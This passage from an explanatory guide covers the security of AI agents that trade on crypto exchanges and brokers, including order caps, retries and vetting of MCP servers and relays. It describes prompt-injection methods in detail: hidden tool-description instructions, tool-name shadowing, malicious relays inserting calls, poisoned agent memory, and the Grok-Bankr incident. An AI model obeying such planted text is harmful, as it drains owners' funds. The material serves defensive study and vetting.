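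Trade permission is usually broad. Coinbase API keys have a few simple permissions, such as View, Trade and Transfer, while OAuth permissions can be limited to particular resources and actions. According to Bulusu, the November update also lets owners choose product permissions. An owner who wants the agent only to buy ether outright would need to check whether those permissions can exclude futures.

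### Withdrawals on or off

Turning withdrawals off prevents the simplest theft, in which an attacker sends the money to an outside address. Coinbase for Agents has no tool that can send money out, except for x402 payments to approved data providers. Each payment can be up to 5 USDC, so 100 payments could cost $500. Coinbase notes that its servers do not enforce a research budget typed into the chat, though other account controls may apply.

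"No withdrawals" describes the agent's tools, but a stolen API key may still allow withdrawals. Coinbase's general documentation says Transfer permission lets an application send funds off the platform, and elsewhere Coinbase treats it as permission for deposits and withdrawals. Yet the setup steps for the command-line program tell owners to enable both Trade and Transfer, so a thief with that key might be able to withdraw money through Coinbase's ordinary API. The agent needs Transfer permission to move funds between portfolios, so an owner who doesn't want it to do so should leave the permission off.

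The choice of permissions matters even more at Kraken, because its program includes ten funding commands. Kraken's *API key permissions* lists the permissions each kind of use requires and warns that extra permissions add risk if someone steals the key.

An attacker can also take money through trades alone, without permission to withdraw from the victim's account. In 2018, thieves used a fake Binance website to collect customers' logins, then created trading keys on those accounts. According to Trend Micro's *Large-Scale Heist of Cryptocurrency Exchange Binance Fails*, they used the keys to buy large amounts of a token called Viacoin within two minutes. The sellers were 31 accounts, presumably the thieves' own, that had accumulated Viacoin beforehand. The thieves then tried to withdraw the proceeds from the selling accounts, but Binance's risk system caught the attempt.

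### Main or separate account

Coinbase recommends creating a separate portfolio for the agent, putting in only what the owner is willing to lose, and giving the agent access to nothing else. If the agent makes only ordinary purchases without borrowed money, the owner can lose no more than the portfolio's balance. The owner should avoid approving a second portfolio, because an agent with write access to both may be able to refill one from the other.

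Coinbase instructs agents to explain a dedicated portfolio only if the user asks how to limit access, where to find portfolios or how to create one. An owner who relies on the agent for setup advice may therefore never hear about this option.

Separate portfolios also support only ordinary crypto trading. Coinbase offers US futures only in the default portfolio, so an owner who wants the agent to trade futures has to give it access to that portfolio. This limitation is unfortunate because leverage makes a separate account more valuable for futures than for ordinary purchases.

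According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can trade only in a dedicated "Agentic" account, so a bad trade can't lose money in the owner's other accounts, such as retirement savings. The agent can still read the account numbers, balances and order histories of all the owner's Robinhood accounts. Inskip notes that Robinhood doesn't cap order size, so one order could use the Agentic account's entire balance.

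Interactive Brokers also limits what an agent can read, since each authorization covers a single account. Its optional Autonomous Trading service, launched in October 2026, confines the agent to an "AI Partition" that the owner funds with cash. There, the agent can trade eligible stocks and stock options but can't borrow or sell short.

### Approving each order or setting limits

TradeStation promises that no order goes out without the account owner's explicit confirmation, and the account's existing permissions and risk controls still apply. The confirmation step protects the owner from orders they would recognize as wrong, but the agent can't trade while they are asleep. Inskip found that TradeStation publishes less about its safety checks than the higher-ranked brokers, so it's worth rejecting a small test order to see what happens.

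By default, an agent connected to Interactive Brokers can only draft an instruction, which the owner then reviews and submits in one of the broker's own apps. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* gave Webull's MCP server its highest grade for autonomy, but since September 29, 2026, the hosted version has held each order until the owner confirms it in Webull. The local version still sends orders directly.

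The default setting for trade approvals can depend on which agent the owner uses. Robinhood advertises approvals as on by default, and Inskip reports that this is true of Robinhood's built-in agents. For outside agents connected through MCP, the setting is off by default and wasn't yet available to everyone. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent told to act without asking can place trades without confirmation.

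Before placing an order at tastytrade, an agent must simulate that exact order, which produces a token that lasts 60 seconds. This stops the agent from previewing one share and then ordering a thousand. But the agent can use the token on its own, so no person has to see or approve the order.

Even real approval helps only if the owner spots the mistake. Inskip told Claude that she expected USO, an oil fund, to reach $140 within two weeks, and asked it to prepare an options trade. Claude chose the later of two expiration dates partly because it offered an extra week "for the same cost". But the extra week was a disadvantage. Inskip calculated that if the fund reached $140 just before the earlier date, the position expiring later would be worth about $6.30 a share and the one expiring earlier about $8.30. An owner who knew less about options might well have approved the draft.

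Interactive Brokers lets an agent trade alone only after the owner has approved and completed at least ten of its trades, each worth $100 or more, over two weeks. This gives the owner some practice, but the owner can learn little from ten trades in a calm market about what the agent will do in a crash.

### Coinbase's caps and their gaps

Coinbase lets owners set two caps in US dollars, one on the value of each order and one on the total value of all orders over the last 24 hours. Its servers check every new or edited order and reject any that would exceed a cap. If a cap applies, they also reject orders whose value they can't determine. The agent can look up the caps but can't change them through its tools. A cap of zero pauses all the agent's orders, but cancellations always go through.

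Because Coinbase's limit covers a rolling 24-hour period, an agent that has spent the full amount can't spend it again until the first orders are 24 hours old. If a $2,000 limit reset at midnight instead, an agent could spend $2,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $2,000 ten minutes later.

The biggest gap is that no cap applies unless the owner sets one. If an owner connects an agent but never opens the settings page, only the portfolio's balance limits the agent.

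Market orders can also exceed a cap, because Coinbase checks only its estimate of their value. An order estimated at $490 passes a $500 cap even if it ends up costing $530. Specifying the amount to spend prevents this for ordinary purchases, but not for US futures, because the agent must place those market orders by number of contracts.

The caps don't apply to closing a position, take-profit and stop-loss exits attached to an order, conversions, or transfers between portfolios. Exempting exits keeps a cap from trapping the owner in a losing position, but it also means the cap won't stop an exit at a terrible price.

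Webull and tastytrade also offer caps, but the defaults may be too high for a small account. Webull's local server allows up to $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order by default, and tastytrade's default cap is $50,000 of buying power. Both servers run on the owner's computer, so an agent that can edit files there might be able to change the settings. Coinbase keeps its caps on its own servers, so an agent can't change them by editing local files.

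| Venue and connection | Where the agent can trade | Approval of each order | Caps on orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase, general MCP connection | Portfolios the owner selects | Not enforced by Coinbase | Per order and per 24 hours, if the owner sets them |
| Robinhood, outside agent | One dedicated account | Optional, off by default | None |
| Interactive Brokers, standard | One account, drafts only | Owner submits every order | None documented |
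| Interactive Brokers, autonomous | A cash-funded partition | None | Funding limits and product restrictions |
| TradeStation | The owner's account | Required | None published |
| Webull, hosted | Accounts the owner selects | Required | Available |
| Webull, local | The owner's main account | None | $10,000 and 1,000 shares per order by default |

### How much an agent can lose without a withdrawal

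Suppose the owner sets caps of $500 per order and $2,000 per 24 hours. The agent, through error or manipulation, places four orders to sell tokens worth $500 each at a fair price. Every order fills 20% below that price, so the owner receives $400 and loses $100 each time:

$$4 \times \$500 \times 0.20 = \$400 \text{ a day}$$

The $400 has gone to whoever bought the tokens, who could be the attacker, without any withdrawal or any order that exceeded a cap. If the agent instead buys at 20% above the fair price, the loss is slightly smaller, at $333 a day, because each $500 buys tokens worth about $417.

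The example assumes that the agent has enough to sell, that it uses the whole daily allowance and that Coinbase values each order at the fair price. It also leaves out fees and leverage. The 20% gap is the least realistic assumption for a major currency such as ether. A 2024 Coinbase help page describes a safeguard that stops a market order once it has moved the price by more than 10%. With a 10% gap, the sales in the example would lose $200 a day.

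That safeguard is based on the last trade price, though, so it helps less if someone has already pushed the price of a rarely traded token away from its fair value. Coinbase's *Trading Rules* still warn that market orders can fill at significantly worse prices than the last trade. A limit order can also be set at a bad price. For example, moomoo's *Price Protection for Cryptocurrency Orders* allows sell orders at up to 20% below the market price. The owner's checking layer can reject such an order if it has a slippage cap and a list of permitted tokens.

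Actions exempt from the cap could increase the loss. If the agent opened $2,000 of futures positions at prices 20% too high and closed them at prices 20% too low, only the opening orders would count toward the cap, and the loss would be about $800. A stop-loss order set too close to the market could force a sale at a bad price without counting toward the cap. Transfers don't lose money themselves, but they can add money to the agent's portfolio that it could then lose. Conversions between dollars and USDC should normally cost little. Data payments have their own limits, so they would add to the total loss.

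A daily cap only slows losses. At $400 a day, an unattended $10,000 account would lose half its value in 13 days. If the agent could trade only in a separate $1,000 portfolio, the loss from ordinary trades would stop at $1,000. The owner needs both protections and a way to notice losses before the money runs out.

### How a retry becomes a second order

Suppose the agent sends an order to buy $500 of ether and the exchange fills it, but the connection drops before the reply arrives. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the order reached the exchange. If it sends the order again, the exchange treats it as a new order, and the owner has bought $1,000 of ether. Coinbase's per-order cap wouldn't block the second order, because each order is within the limit. The 24-hour cap would block it only if less than $500 of the allowance remained after the first.

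A client order identifier prevents a retry from placing a duplicate order, much as a unique code prevents a duplicate x402 payment. The agent's software saves the identifier before sending the order and reuses it after a timeout. Under Coinbase's *Create Order*, the exchange then returns the existing order instead of creating another. But if the agent writes a new request with a new identifier, the exchange will treat it as a new order. The software should therefore store the identifier outside the conversation, so that a retry doesn't depend on the model reproducing it correctly.

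Exchanges handle repeated codes differently. BitGo's *Place Order* describes two connections, one that returns the original order when a code is repeated and another that returns an error. An agent could mistake that error for a failed purchase and try again with a new code. Coinbase's separate interface for professional traders requires a code to differ only from the codes of open orders. That rule alone wouldn't stop a retry from duplicating an order that had already been filled.

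Sometimes it is safest not to retry. For its Global Derivatives, which include perpetual futures, Coinbase tells agents to leave out the code and to check orders and fills after an uncertain result. It doesn't offer previews or confirmation cards for those contracts either, so some of the riskiest products have the fewest safeguards against mistakes. Similarly, a program by the developer texascoding for trading on Kalshi, a prediction market, repeats a price lookup after a timeout but never resends an order automatically.

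### Coinbase's tests of different apps and models

The owner's choice of app and model also affects what happens to an order. In Coinbase's tests, the web versions of Claude and ChatGPT reliably placed orders when the instructions were clear, but only Claude asked for confirmation first. Weaker models in the tests sometimes picked the wrong product.

The same company's apps could behave differently too. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that its web version placed, except that Sonnet 4.6 went ahead when the request included an explicit authorization. GPT-5.5 Pro didn't seem to find the Coinbase connection on its own. The tests suggest that an owner who changes apps may lose a confirmation step without changing anything at the exchange. Coinbase gives no error rates or number of trials, so it isn't possible to tell from the tests which combination is safest.

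Coinbase recommends naming the order type, amount, currency and portfolio in a single instruction, and using a stronger model for vague or multi-step requests. An owner can test a new connection with an order for 1 USDC worth of ether, then use the Coinbase app to check the product, portfolio and fill.

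## Vetting tool servers, skills and model relays

An owner who sets sensible limits at the exchange still relies on other people's code to send instructions there. An MCP server, skill or model relay can cause a bad trade by giving the model misleading text, or by running code that changes an order or steals a key. These programs are hard to check before installation because the dangerous part may be text the owner never sees or an update that arrives months later.

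A tool's access depends on where it runs. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that a tool on the owner's computer usually can't see the conversation unless the model passes parts of it along. But the tool inherits the agent's access to files, which often include saved keys. A server on someone else's computer can't read those files.

### Hidden instructions in a tool description

An MCP server gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model needs these descriptions to choose a tool, but it may also obey instructions hidden in them. Many apps don't show the descriptions to the owner by default.

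Beretta, Carlock and Pease, in *MCP Tools*, demonstrate this with a code-formatting tool whose description specifies the whole conversation as an input. When they connected the tool to GitHub Copilot, the model supplied details of the user's files, computer and other tools. A price-lookup tool could collect an owner's holdings and trading plans in the same way. Sometimes the name of an input is enough, because a model may fill in a field called "summary of environment details" without further instructions.

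Before approving a server, the owner should read its full tool definitions in a program that displays invisible characters, because attackers can use those characters to hide instructions. The owner should probably reject a tool that requests more than its job requires, such as a price lookup that asks for the chat history.

A second model can help with this review. Beretta and colleagues used one that flagged several malicious examples. But they wrote the examples themselves and describe the check as a demonstration, so it isn't clear how many real attacks the model would miss.

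### A server that changes how the agent uses other tools

A tool can do harm even if the agent never calls it. In another example from Beretta and colleagues, the description of a tool that supplies a daily quotation contains a hidden instruction for the model to add a 0.5% fee to every payment made through a different tool and send the fee to the attacker. On a $500 payment, the owner would lose $2.50, and the payment server would have received a valid request.

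MCP's principle that servers shouldn't see into each other doesn't prevent this, because the model reads all their descriptions together. An exchange order has no field for a second recipient, so an attacker would have to change the hidden instruction, perhaps to request a worse price that is still just inside the owner's slippage cap.

A hostile server can also offer a tool with the same name as one of the exchange's tools and describe it as the safer choice. If the model chooses that tool, the attacker receives the order and can return a false confirmation.

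The simplest protection is to connect a trading agent to as few servers as possible and to use a separate agent for everything else. The app should also label each tool with the server it comes from, so that two tools with the same name can't be confused.

### An update that changes a tool after approval

A harmless tool's description or code may change after an owner approves it. Beretta and colleagues warn that such a change doesn't necessarily trigger a new approval request. The July 2026 revision of MCP lets apps keep a copy of a server's tool list for a period that the server sets (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This reduces traffic, but the app can receive a different list when the period ends.

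The owner can save the approved definitions and have the app refuse to trade if they change. The owner can also install one exact version of a program that runs on their own computer and turn off its automatic updates. A hosted server is harder to control because its operator can change the code without changing the description.

Even an official download can be malicious. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, popular open-source software for running a model relay. Versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, published on the main public catalog of Python packages, collected credentials and crypto wallets. Accounts differ on how the attackers did this. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* attributes the attack to dependency confusion, which tricks an installer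 into fetching the wrong package, while Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) attributes it to a stolen publishing credential. An owner who stayed on an earlier version would have avoided both releases.

Staying on an old version is also dangerous. Crosley describes a later LiteLLM flaw that let any logged-in user make the relay send its model-provider keys to an address the user chose. Every final release before August 9, 2026 had this flaw. An owner should pin the relay to one version but review security updates promptly.

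### A skill that reads stored keys

A malicious skill may not need to place a trade if it can find the exchange key. Agents often keep keys in a plain text file called .env, and a skill's code can usually open any file that the agent can.

Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* reported in April 2025 that many MCP programs stored long-term API keys in plain text, often in files that every user and program on the computer could read. The security company found this with official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and the Postgres database. On a Mac, everyone on the machine could read the Claude Desktop app's configuration file. They could also read the saved conversations of the coding apps Cursor and Windsurf, where some owners paste keys. These apps may have changed since, but an owner can check the files' permissions in a minute.

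Changing a key file can be as useful to a thief as reading it. A community-made server for the design program Figma saved its key in a file that, on some computers, any user could also edit. Trail of Bits points out that an attacker could replace the owner's key with one for their own account. If the service were a crypto exchange, the owner might then deposit money into the attacker's account.

Trail of Bits recommends the encrypted credential stores built into macOS and Windows. These protect a key from someone who copies the file or finds it in a cloud backup, but may not stop a malicious program running under the owner's login from retrieving it. For a trading agent, the checking layer should hold the exchange key, and running that layer under a separate user account is safer.

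### How well scanners detect malicious tools

Hu and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could produce malicious tools and whether existing scanners would catch them. They listed 13 harmful behaviors, including searching for credentials, misusing them, planting false records in the agent's memory and delaying a tool's response. A coding model then wrote a tool for each behavior. A separate program checked that the tool did what the researchers had specified and that its structure differed from earlier ones. If either check failed, the model tried again.

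The models produced working malicious tools despite their safety training. The average cost per tool ranged from $0.013 with GPT-4o to $0.033 with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers built 1,300 standalone tools, 100 for each behavior, which would cost about $43 in total even at the higher price. They also collected 10,573 real tools from public catalogs, inserted malicious code into 5,727 of them, and left the rest unchanged for comparison.

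Hu and colleagues ran both sets through the malware service VirusTotal, two general code checkers, and three agent-tool scanners from Tencent, Cisco and AntGroup. All of them missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a tool is safe. Catalogs also list too many tools for people to review carefully. One already listed more than 934,000 skills.

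The study doesn't measure how many tools in those catalogs are malicious, because the researchers made the malicious ones themselves. Ordinary programming mistakes may be a more common problem. Beretta and colleagues cite a March 2025 survey of public MCP servers in which 43% of those tested had command injection flaws, which can let an attacker run commands on the server's computer. With such a flaw, an honest developer's price-lookup server could expose an exchange key stored on the same machine.

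### What MCP authorization covers

A stolen credential does less damage if it expires quickly and works with only one server. MCP's authorization rules, which build on OAuth, are meant to produce such credentials. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), the November 2025 revision, makes authorization optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow the rules, while servers that run as local programs should not. Local servers therefore often rely on API keys in configuration files, with the storage problems that Trail of Bits found.

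The July 2026 revision has stricter rules for servers that do use authorization. According to the Model Context Protocol, the server must publish a document that apps can use to find which service issues its tokens. WorkOS explains that the app must state which server it wants a token for, and Sage IT adds that the server must check that the token was issued for it. If a news server receives a token issued for it and tries to use that token on the exchange's server, the exchange's server should refuse it.

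Apps must also check who issued a login reply, if the reply includes that information. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), they must not reuse their own credentials from one authorization service at another. The protocol also requires PKCE, which prevents someone who intercepts a login code from exchanging it for a token.

An exchange that follows all these rules can still receive a bad order. The rules establish where a token is valid, but a dishonest server operator who receives a valid trading token can place any order it permits. The rules also don't cover tool descriptions and can't protect the conversation from a model relay.

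### What researchers found in 428 relays

A relay can do more damage than most MCP servers because it handles the whole conversation and every tool call, whichever server the call is for. The owner may also be using more relays than they realize. Crosley gives the example of a reseller that buys access from an aggregator, which uses OpenRouter, a large commercial relay. The owner's app shows only the reseller.

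In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid relays bought on Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's account of the full paper, they ran a coding agent through each relay in an isolated environment and executed every tool call it returned. They also planted credentials in the traffic, including monitored Amazon Web Services keys and the private key to a wallet holding a little ether.

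| What happened | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| The relay inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| It did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Someone used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
| Someone took ether from the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The theft of ether shows the risk to a trading agent most directly, although the wallet held less than $50. The thief didn't need to change a tool call, so the owner would have seen nothing unusual in the conversation.

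About 2% of the relays inserted malicious code. The rate was slightly higher among paid relays, but one case in 28 is too few to tell whether paid relays are safer or more dangerous. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities, and the study left out relays sold to large companies, so the figures may be of little use for judging a well-known commercial service.

Two of the relays would have passed a short test. One started inserting code only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent ran commands without asking for approval and was working on a programming project in Rust or Go. Liu and colleagues may have missed other relays that insert code only under conditions their tests never met.

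An honest relay can also expose its customers. The researchers set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people soon routed traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens (the pieces of text that models process) and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without approval, so a hostile operator could have changed a command and the agent would have run it immediately.

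### Why a later study found no malicious code

Wu and colleagues found no confirmed insertion at the 20 relays they tested in October 2026. This doesn't contradict the earlier study. If 2.1% of all relays inserted malicious code, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. They also used only harmless requests and chose relays that accepted a credit card or PayPal and had an English website.

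They did find other problems that could affect trading. Five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the model company's own service did for the same request. One reported 4,416 tokens for a request that should have used 36. The relay might have added hidden instructions before the owner's text or inflated the count. At least one of the five charged for the extra tokens.

A relay can also substitute a cheaper model, so an agent may trade using a different model from the one its owner tested. Seven of the ten low-price relays gave noticeably different answers from the official service for at least one of the two models tested, compared with two of the ten others. The gap between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and changed settings could explain some of the different answers.

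Partial substitution is especially hard to detect. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of the answers from GPT-6 Astra with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time.

### Why agents don't block changed tool calls

Fu and colleagues tested what agents do when a relay changes a reply. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls and inserted each one into three software tasks, giving 1,200 runs for each setup. None of the four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any of the malicious calls.

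More cautious settings didn't help. Claude Code's planning mode forbids changes only through the prompt, so the app still ran a malicious call that the relay had inserted. Some agents can ask a model to review risky actions, but those requests passed through the same relay. The study left out settings in which a person approves each action, so it doesn't show whether human approval would help.

The owner probably wouldn't have noticed from the results. In a test with four models, inserting a malicious call lowered the task completion rate by 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points.

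Two added defenses helped somewhat. A list of allowed web domains and software packages stopped 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. A separate reviewing model that connected directly to its provider stopped 39% to 64%, depending on the model and on how well the attack was disguised. Both defenses also blocked harmless actions, which made up about half of everything one reviewer blocked.

Liu and colleagues got a much better result from a similar list, which blocked all 1,000 of their attack samples and only 1% of harmless commands. But every sample downloaded something from an unlisted address or installed an unlisted package, which is what the list was designed to catch. Fu and colleagues also included attacks such as faulty code that contacts no outside address. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, an attacker who knew about the list bypassed it every time.

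An exchange order is easier to check than a software command because it has only a few fields. But a $500 cap won't stop a relay from changing $100 to $500, or a purchase to a sale. Comparing the order at the exchange with the tool call the app received won't reveal the change, because the relay altered the call before it reached the app. The owner could still spot the change on a confirmation screen in the exchange's own app, which the relay can't alter.

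A more complete solution would be for the model company to sign each tool call so the app could detect any change. Blake Crosley writes that Liu and colleagues proposed this but found no major model company that offered it. Signatures also wouldn't stop a relay from reading a key in the conversation.

### Relays inside attested hardware

Another approach lets the owner keep using a relay but prevents its operator from reading the traffic. Xie and colleagues built a relay called AEGIS that handles the conversation inside an enclave, a part of the computer isolated from its operator. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the code running there, a step known as attestation. A small program on the owner's computer sends the conversation only if this fingerprint matches that of code the owner has reviewed.

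In tests, the design blocked every kind of attack Liu and colleagues had described, including theft of keys from the conversation. It added about 6 milliseconds to a small request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply, about a second.

The protection depends on how well the code is reviewed. The part that handles the conversation has only 851 lines, so a review is realistic. Xie and colleagues planted ten flaws in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. A skilled attacker might hide a flaw better than the researchers did.

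Several risks remain even if the code is sound:

- The operator still sees the size and timing of messages, from which someone may be able to reconstruct parts of a reply.
- The operator sees the credential that the owner uses to log in to the relay.
- The operator can delay or refuse requests, which could leave an agent unable to close a losing position.
- An attacker may find a flaw in the hardware that lets them look inside the enclave.
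- The enclave faithfully delivers a bad order if the model itself produced it, for example after reading a malicious message.

The enclave also stops protecting the conversation once it passes the text on. One of the three services in the tests, OpenRouter, is itself a relay and receives the text in readable form. For most owners, connecting directly to the model company is simpler and removes the relay risk.

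### A vetting procedure

The owner should complete these steps before giving a tool access to real money. A failed step doesn't always mean an attack, but it shows the owner what to investigate.

| Step | What to do | What a failure may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Use the official source | Follow the link in the exchange's own documentation and check the publisher's name | An impostor, or an old copy that nobody maintains |
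| Fix the version | Install one exact version and save its digital fingerprint; for a hosted server, save the tool definitions | Someone has replaced the program or changed a tool since the review |
| Run it separately | Give the tool its own user account or container, with no access to the agent's files and connections only to the addresses it needs | The tool tries to read files or contact addresses that its job doesn't require |
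| Limit its credentials | Try a forbidden action, an expired token and a token meant for another server | The permissions are too broad, or the server doesn't check tokens properly |
| Plant test credentials | Leave a monitored key where the tool or relay can find it | Someone copied the key and used it |
| Review every update | Compare the new code, descriptions and permissions with the approved ones, then repeat the tests | The earlier approval no longer covers the program that is running |

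Running a tool separately protects files and keys, but the model still reads the tool's description, so the owner has to review that text as well.

Each planted key should appear in only one place, so that its use points to a single program. A wallet holding a few dollars can also serve as bait. To test a relay, the owner should send well over 50 requests with the same approval settings as in real trading, since some relays misbehave only under those conditions. If nobody uses the key, the owner has learned fairly little, because a thief may be waiting for a larger balance or may have collected the key for later.

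A small test order can reveal problems that planted keys can't. The owner compares the tool call the app received with the order recorded at the exchange. If the two differ and the owner's checking layer didn't change the order, the MCP server is the likely cause. If the tool call was already wrong, the cause could be the model or the relay. Repeating the request several times over a direct connection to the model company helps show which.

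The owner can also use the direct connection to check a relay's bill, by sending the same request through the relay and directly, then comparing the number of input tokens. A large difference might come from hidden instructions, so the owner should get an explanation from the operator before using the relay for trading. This comparison is worth repeating every few weeks, because a relay can change its behavior without releasing an update. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, seven had started or stopped giving unusual answers.

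## Keeping outside text from becoming an order

An agent that looks only at prices has little advantage over an ordinary bot, so a more useful agent also reads news, company announcements, posts on X and group chats, much of it written by strangers. Prompt injection happens when the agent treats some of that text as an instruction. The agent can then lose its owner's money even if none of its tools are malicious and it uses no relay.

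Models are prone to treating outside text as instructions because everything they read arrives as one stream of tokens. A database program can send a command separately from the words a customer typed into a form, so the database never runs those words. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can label outside text and train a model to ignore instructions in it, but persistent attackers have kept finding ways around these defenses. Banning agents from following any outside instructions would also make them less useful, since an agent may need to follow an exchange's documentation to format a trade order correctly.

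### Three routes from text to order

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, describe what a model has in front of it at step *t* as a context with four parts:

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t)$$

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *d* is outside data such as news and prices, *k* is fixed background knowledge and *h* is the stored history of earlier conversations. The model chooses its next action from all four together, so an attacker who can change one part may change the action. There are three main routes:

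- **Text read now.** The attacker's text arrives in *d*, and the agent acts on it during the same task.
- **Text saved to memory.** The text ends up in *h*, and the agent acts on it later, perhaps while serving a different user.
- **Another agent's output.** The text arrives as data, but the receiving software handles it as *p*, a command from someone entitled to give one.

Malicious tool descriptions and skills also put hostile text into the agent's context. The owner can review these before installing them, which isn't possible for news that hasn't been published yet.

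### Text the agent reads now

Patlan and colleagues tested the first route on ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building crypto agents. They gave an agent an X account and a wallet, and told it to reply to people. When one reply asked for 0.001 ether, the agent sent it, first on a test network and then with real ether. ElizaOS hides the wallet's private key from the model, but this didn't protect the money, because the model could still call the transfer tool.

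The researchers then marked replies as data and told the model not to follow instructions in them. This stopped the attack.

The same defense does nothing against a false report that contains no instruction. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the three models that sold everything after a fake headline also did so after reading a fake press release from 2000, which had cost Emulex $2.2 billion in market value within 16 minutes. Selling on bad news is reasonable if the news is true, so the agent's mistake was to act before checking it.

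Published designs rarely include such a check. In September 2026, Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic trading systems and found none that both tracked where a report came from and looked for confirmation elsewhere. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model. Of the seven systems with public code, two ran programs written by the model on the host computer without a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can reach), and four lacked a component that their paper or documentation described.

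The review covers research systems, so it doesn't show that commercial products have the same gaps. Some of its ratings are matters of judgment. But developers copy these designs, and the most popular one has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Text saved to memory

ElizaOS stores its conversations with all users, on all connected apps, in one database and includes parts of that history in later requests to the model. Patlan and colleagues sent an agent a Discord message that contained a false record of earlier exchanges and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered only the question but saved the whole message. When someone later asked the same agent on X to transfer ether, it sent the money to the attacker's address.

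The person on X had done nothing wrong and their request contained no hostile text, so a filter that checked only new messages would have missed the attack. Marking text as data also failed if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, apparently because the attacker's request then looked like a normal continuation.

In another experiment, the researchers wrote a false instruction directly into an agent's memory database, and the agent redirected a transfer on a test network. This attack is harder to carry out because it requires access to the database, but many ElizaOS agents use online storage that an attacker might break into.

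Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks, to measure the problem. Its main part has 135 multi-step tasks, such as checking the price of ether and placing a limit order, and 564 attacks. The attacks try to change a detail of the request, add another action or replace the requested action. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, putting the same core attack text either in outside data or in a simulated memory.

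Attacks through memory succeeded more often than attacks in outside data on every model. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, memory attacks worked 55.1% of the time, and attacks in outside data almost never worked. The comparison favored the outside-data attacks, which used persuasive language that named the user and the model, while the memory attacks had only a neutral label.

The 55.1% figure applies only if the attacker has already planted the false memory and the agent retrieves it. A full attack would succeed less often.

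Warnings in the prompt, including an instruction to ask for confirmation before any transaction, worked well against attacks in outside data but poorly against false memories, which can state that the owner has already approved the action. Additional training worked much better. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 2,199 blockchain requests with planted memories and 3,000 ordinary requests. The success rate of 121 attacks fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model did slightly better on ordinary tasks. But the tests used only single-step tasks, and the attacks resembled those in the training data. An attacker who adapted to the new model might do better.

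All of these models are now old, and newer tests mostly cover text that the agent reads during the task, so it is unclear how well current models resist false memories. Commercial products have had the same weakness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a malicious website or document planted an instruction in the app's saved memories, causing the app to send the user's later conversations to the attacker. In a trading app, those conversations could reveal the owner's holdings and planned orders.

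### How Grok's reply became a Bankr transfer

Bankr is a service that trades and transfers crypto for people who type requests in ordinary language, including in public posts on X. It automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of those accounts belongs to Grok, the AI model that answers questions on X.

In March 2025, a user manipulated Grok into sending about 4 ether of trading fees from its wallet, according to Bankless. Bankr responded by ignoring Grok's posts. Its developer told CryptoSlate that Bankr later rewrote its agent and left out the block on Grok (*Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*).

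On May 4, 2026, an attacker exploited the gap. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first sent Grok's wallet a membership token that unlocked Bankr's full transfer tools, then posted an encoded message. Grok reportedly decoded the message into a plain request addressed to Bankr. Bankr carried out the request, sending the attacker 3 billion DRB crypto tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in its AI incident database, values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

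Decoding a message is normally harmless. The loss occurred because Bankr accepted Grok's public reply as an order from the wallet's owner. A stranger could also expand the wallet's permissions by sending it a gift, so the owner couldn't rely on them staying fixed. A list of approved recipients, enforced outside the model, would have blocked the transfer even if Grok and Bankr had behaved the same way.

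Bankr said 80% of the funds were returned. A group representing DRB holders disputed its account and said the attacker offered to return the money only after the group obtained his personal details. Bankr restored a stronger block on Grok and pointed users to optional controls, including a switch that stops Bankr from acting on replies on X.

### What is known about the 14 wallets

A second, larger incident followed two weeks later. In a May 19 post reproduced in Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026), Bankr said that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets and that it had halted swaps, transfers and token launches, and promised to reimburse all losses.

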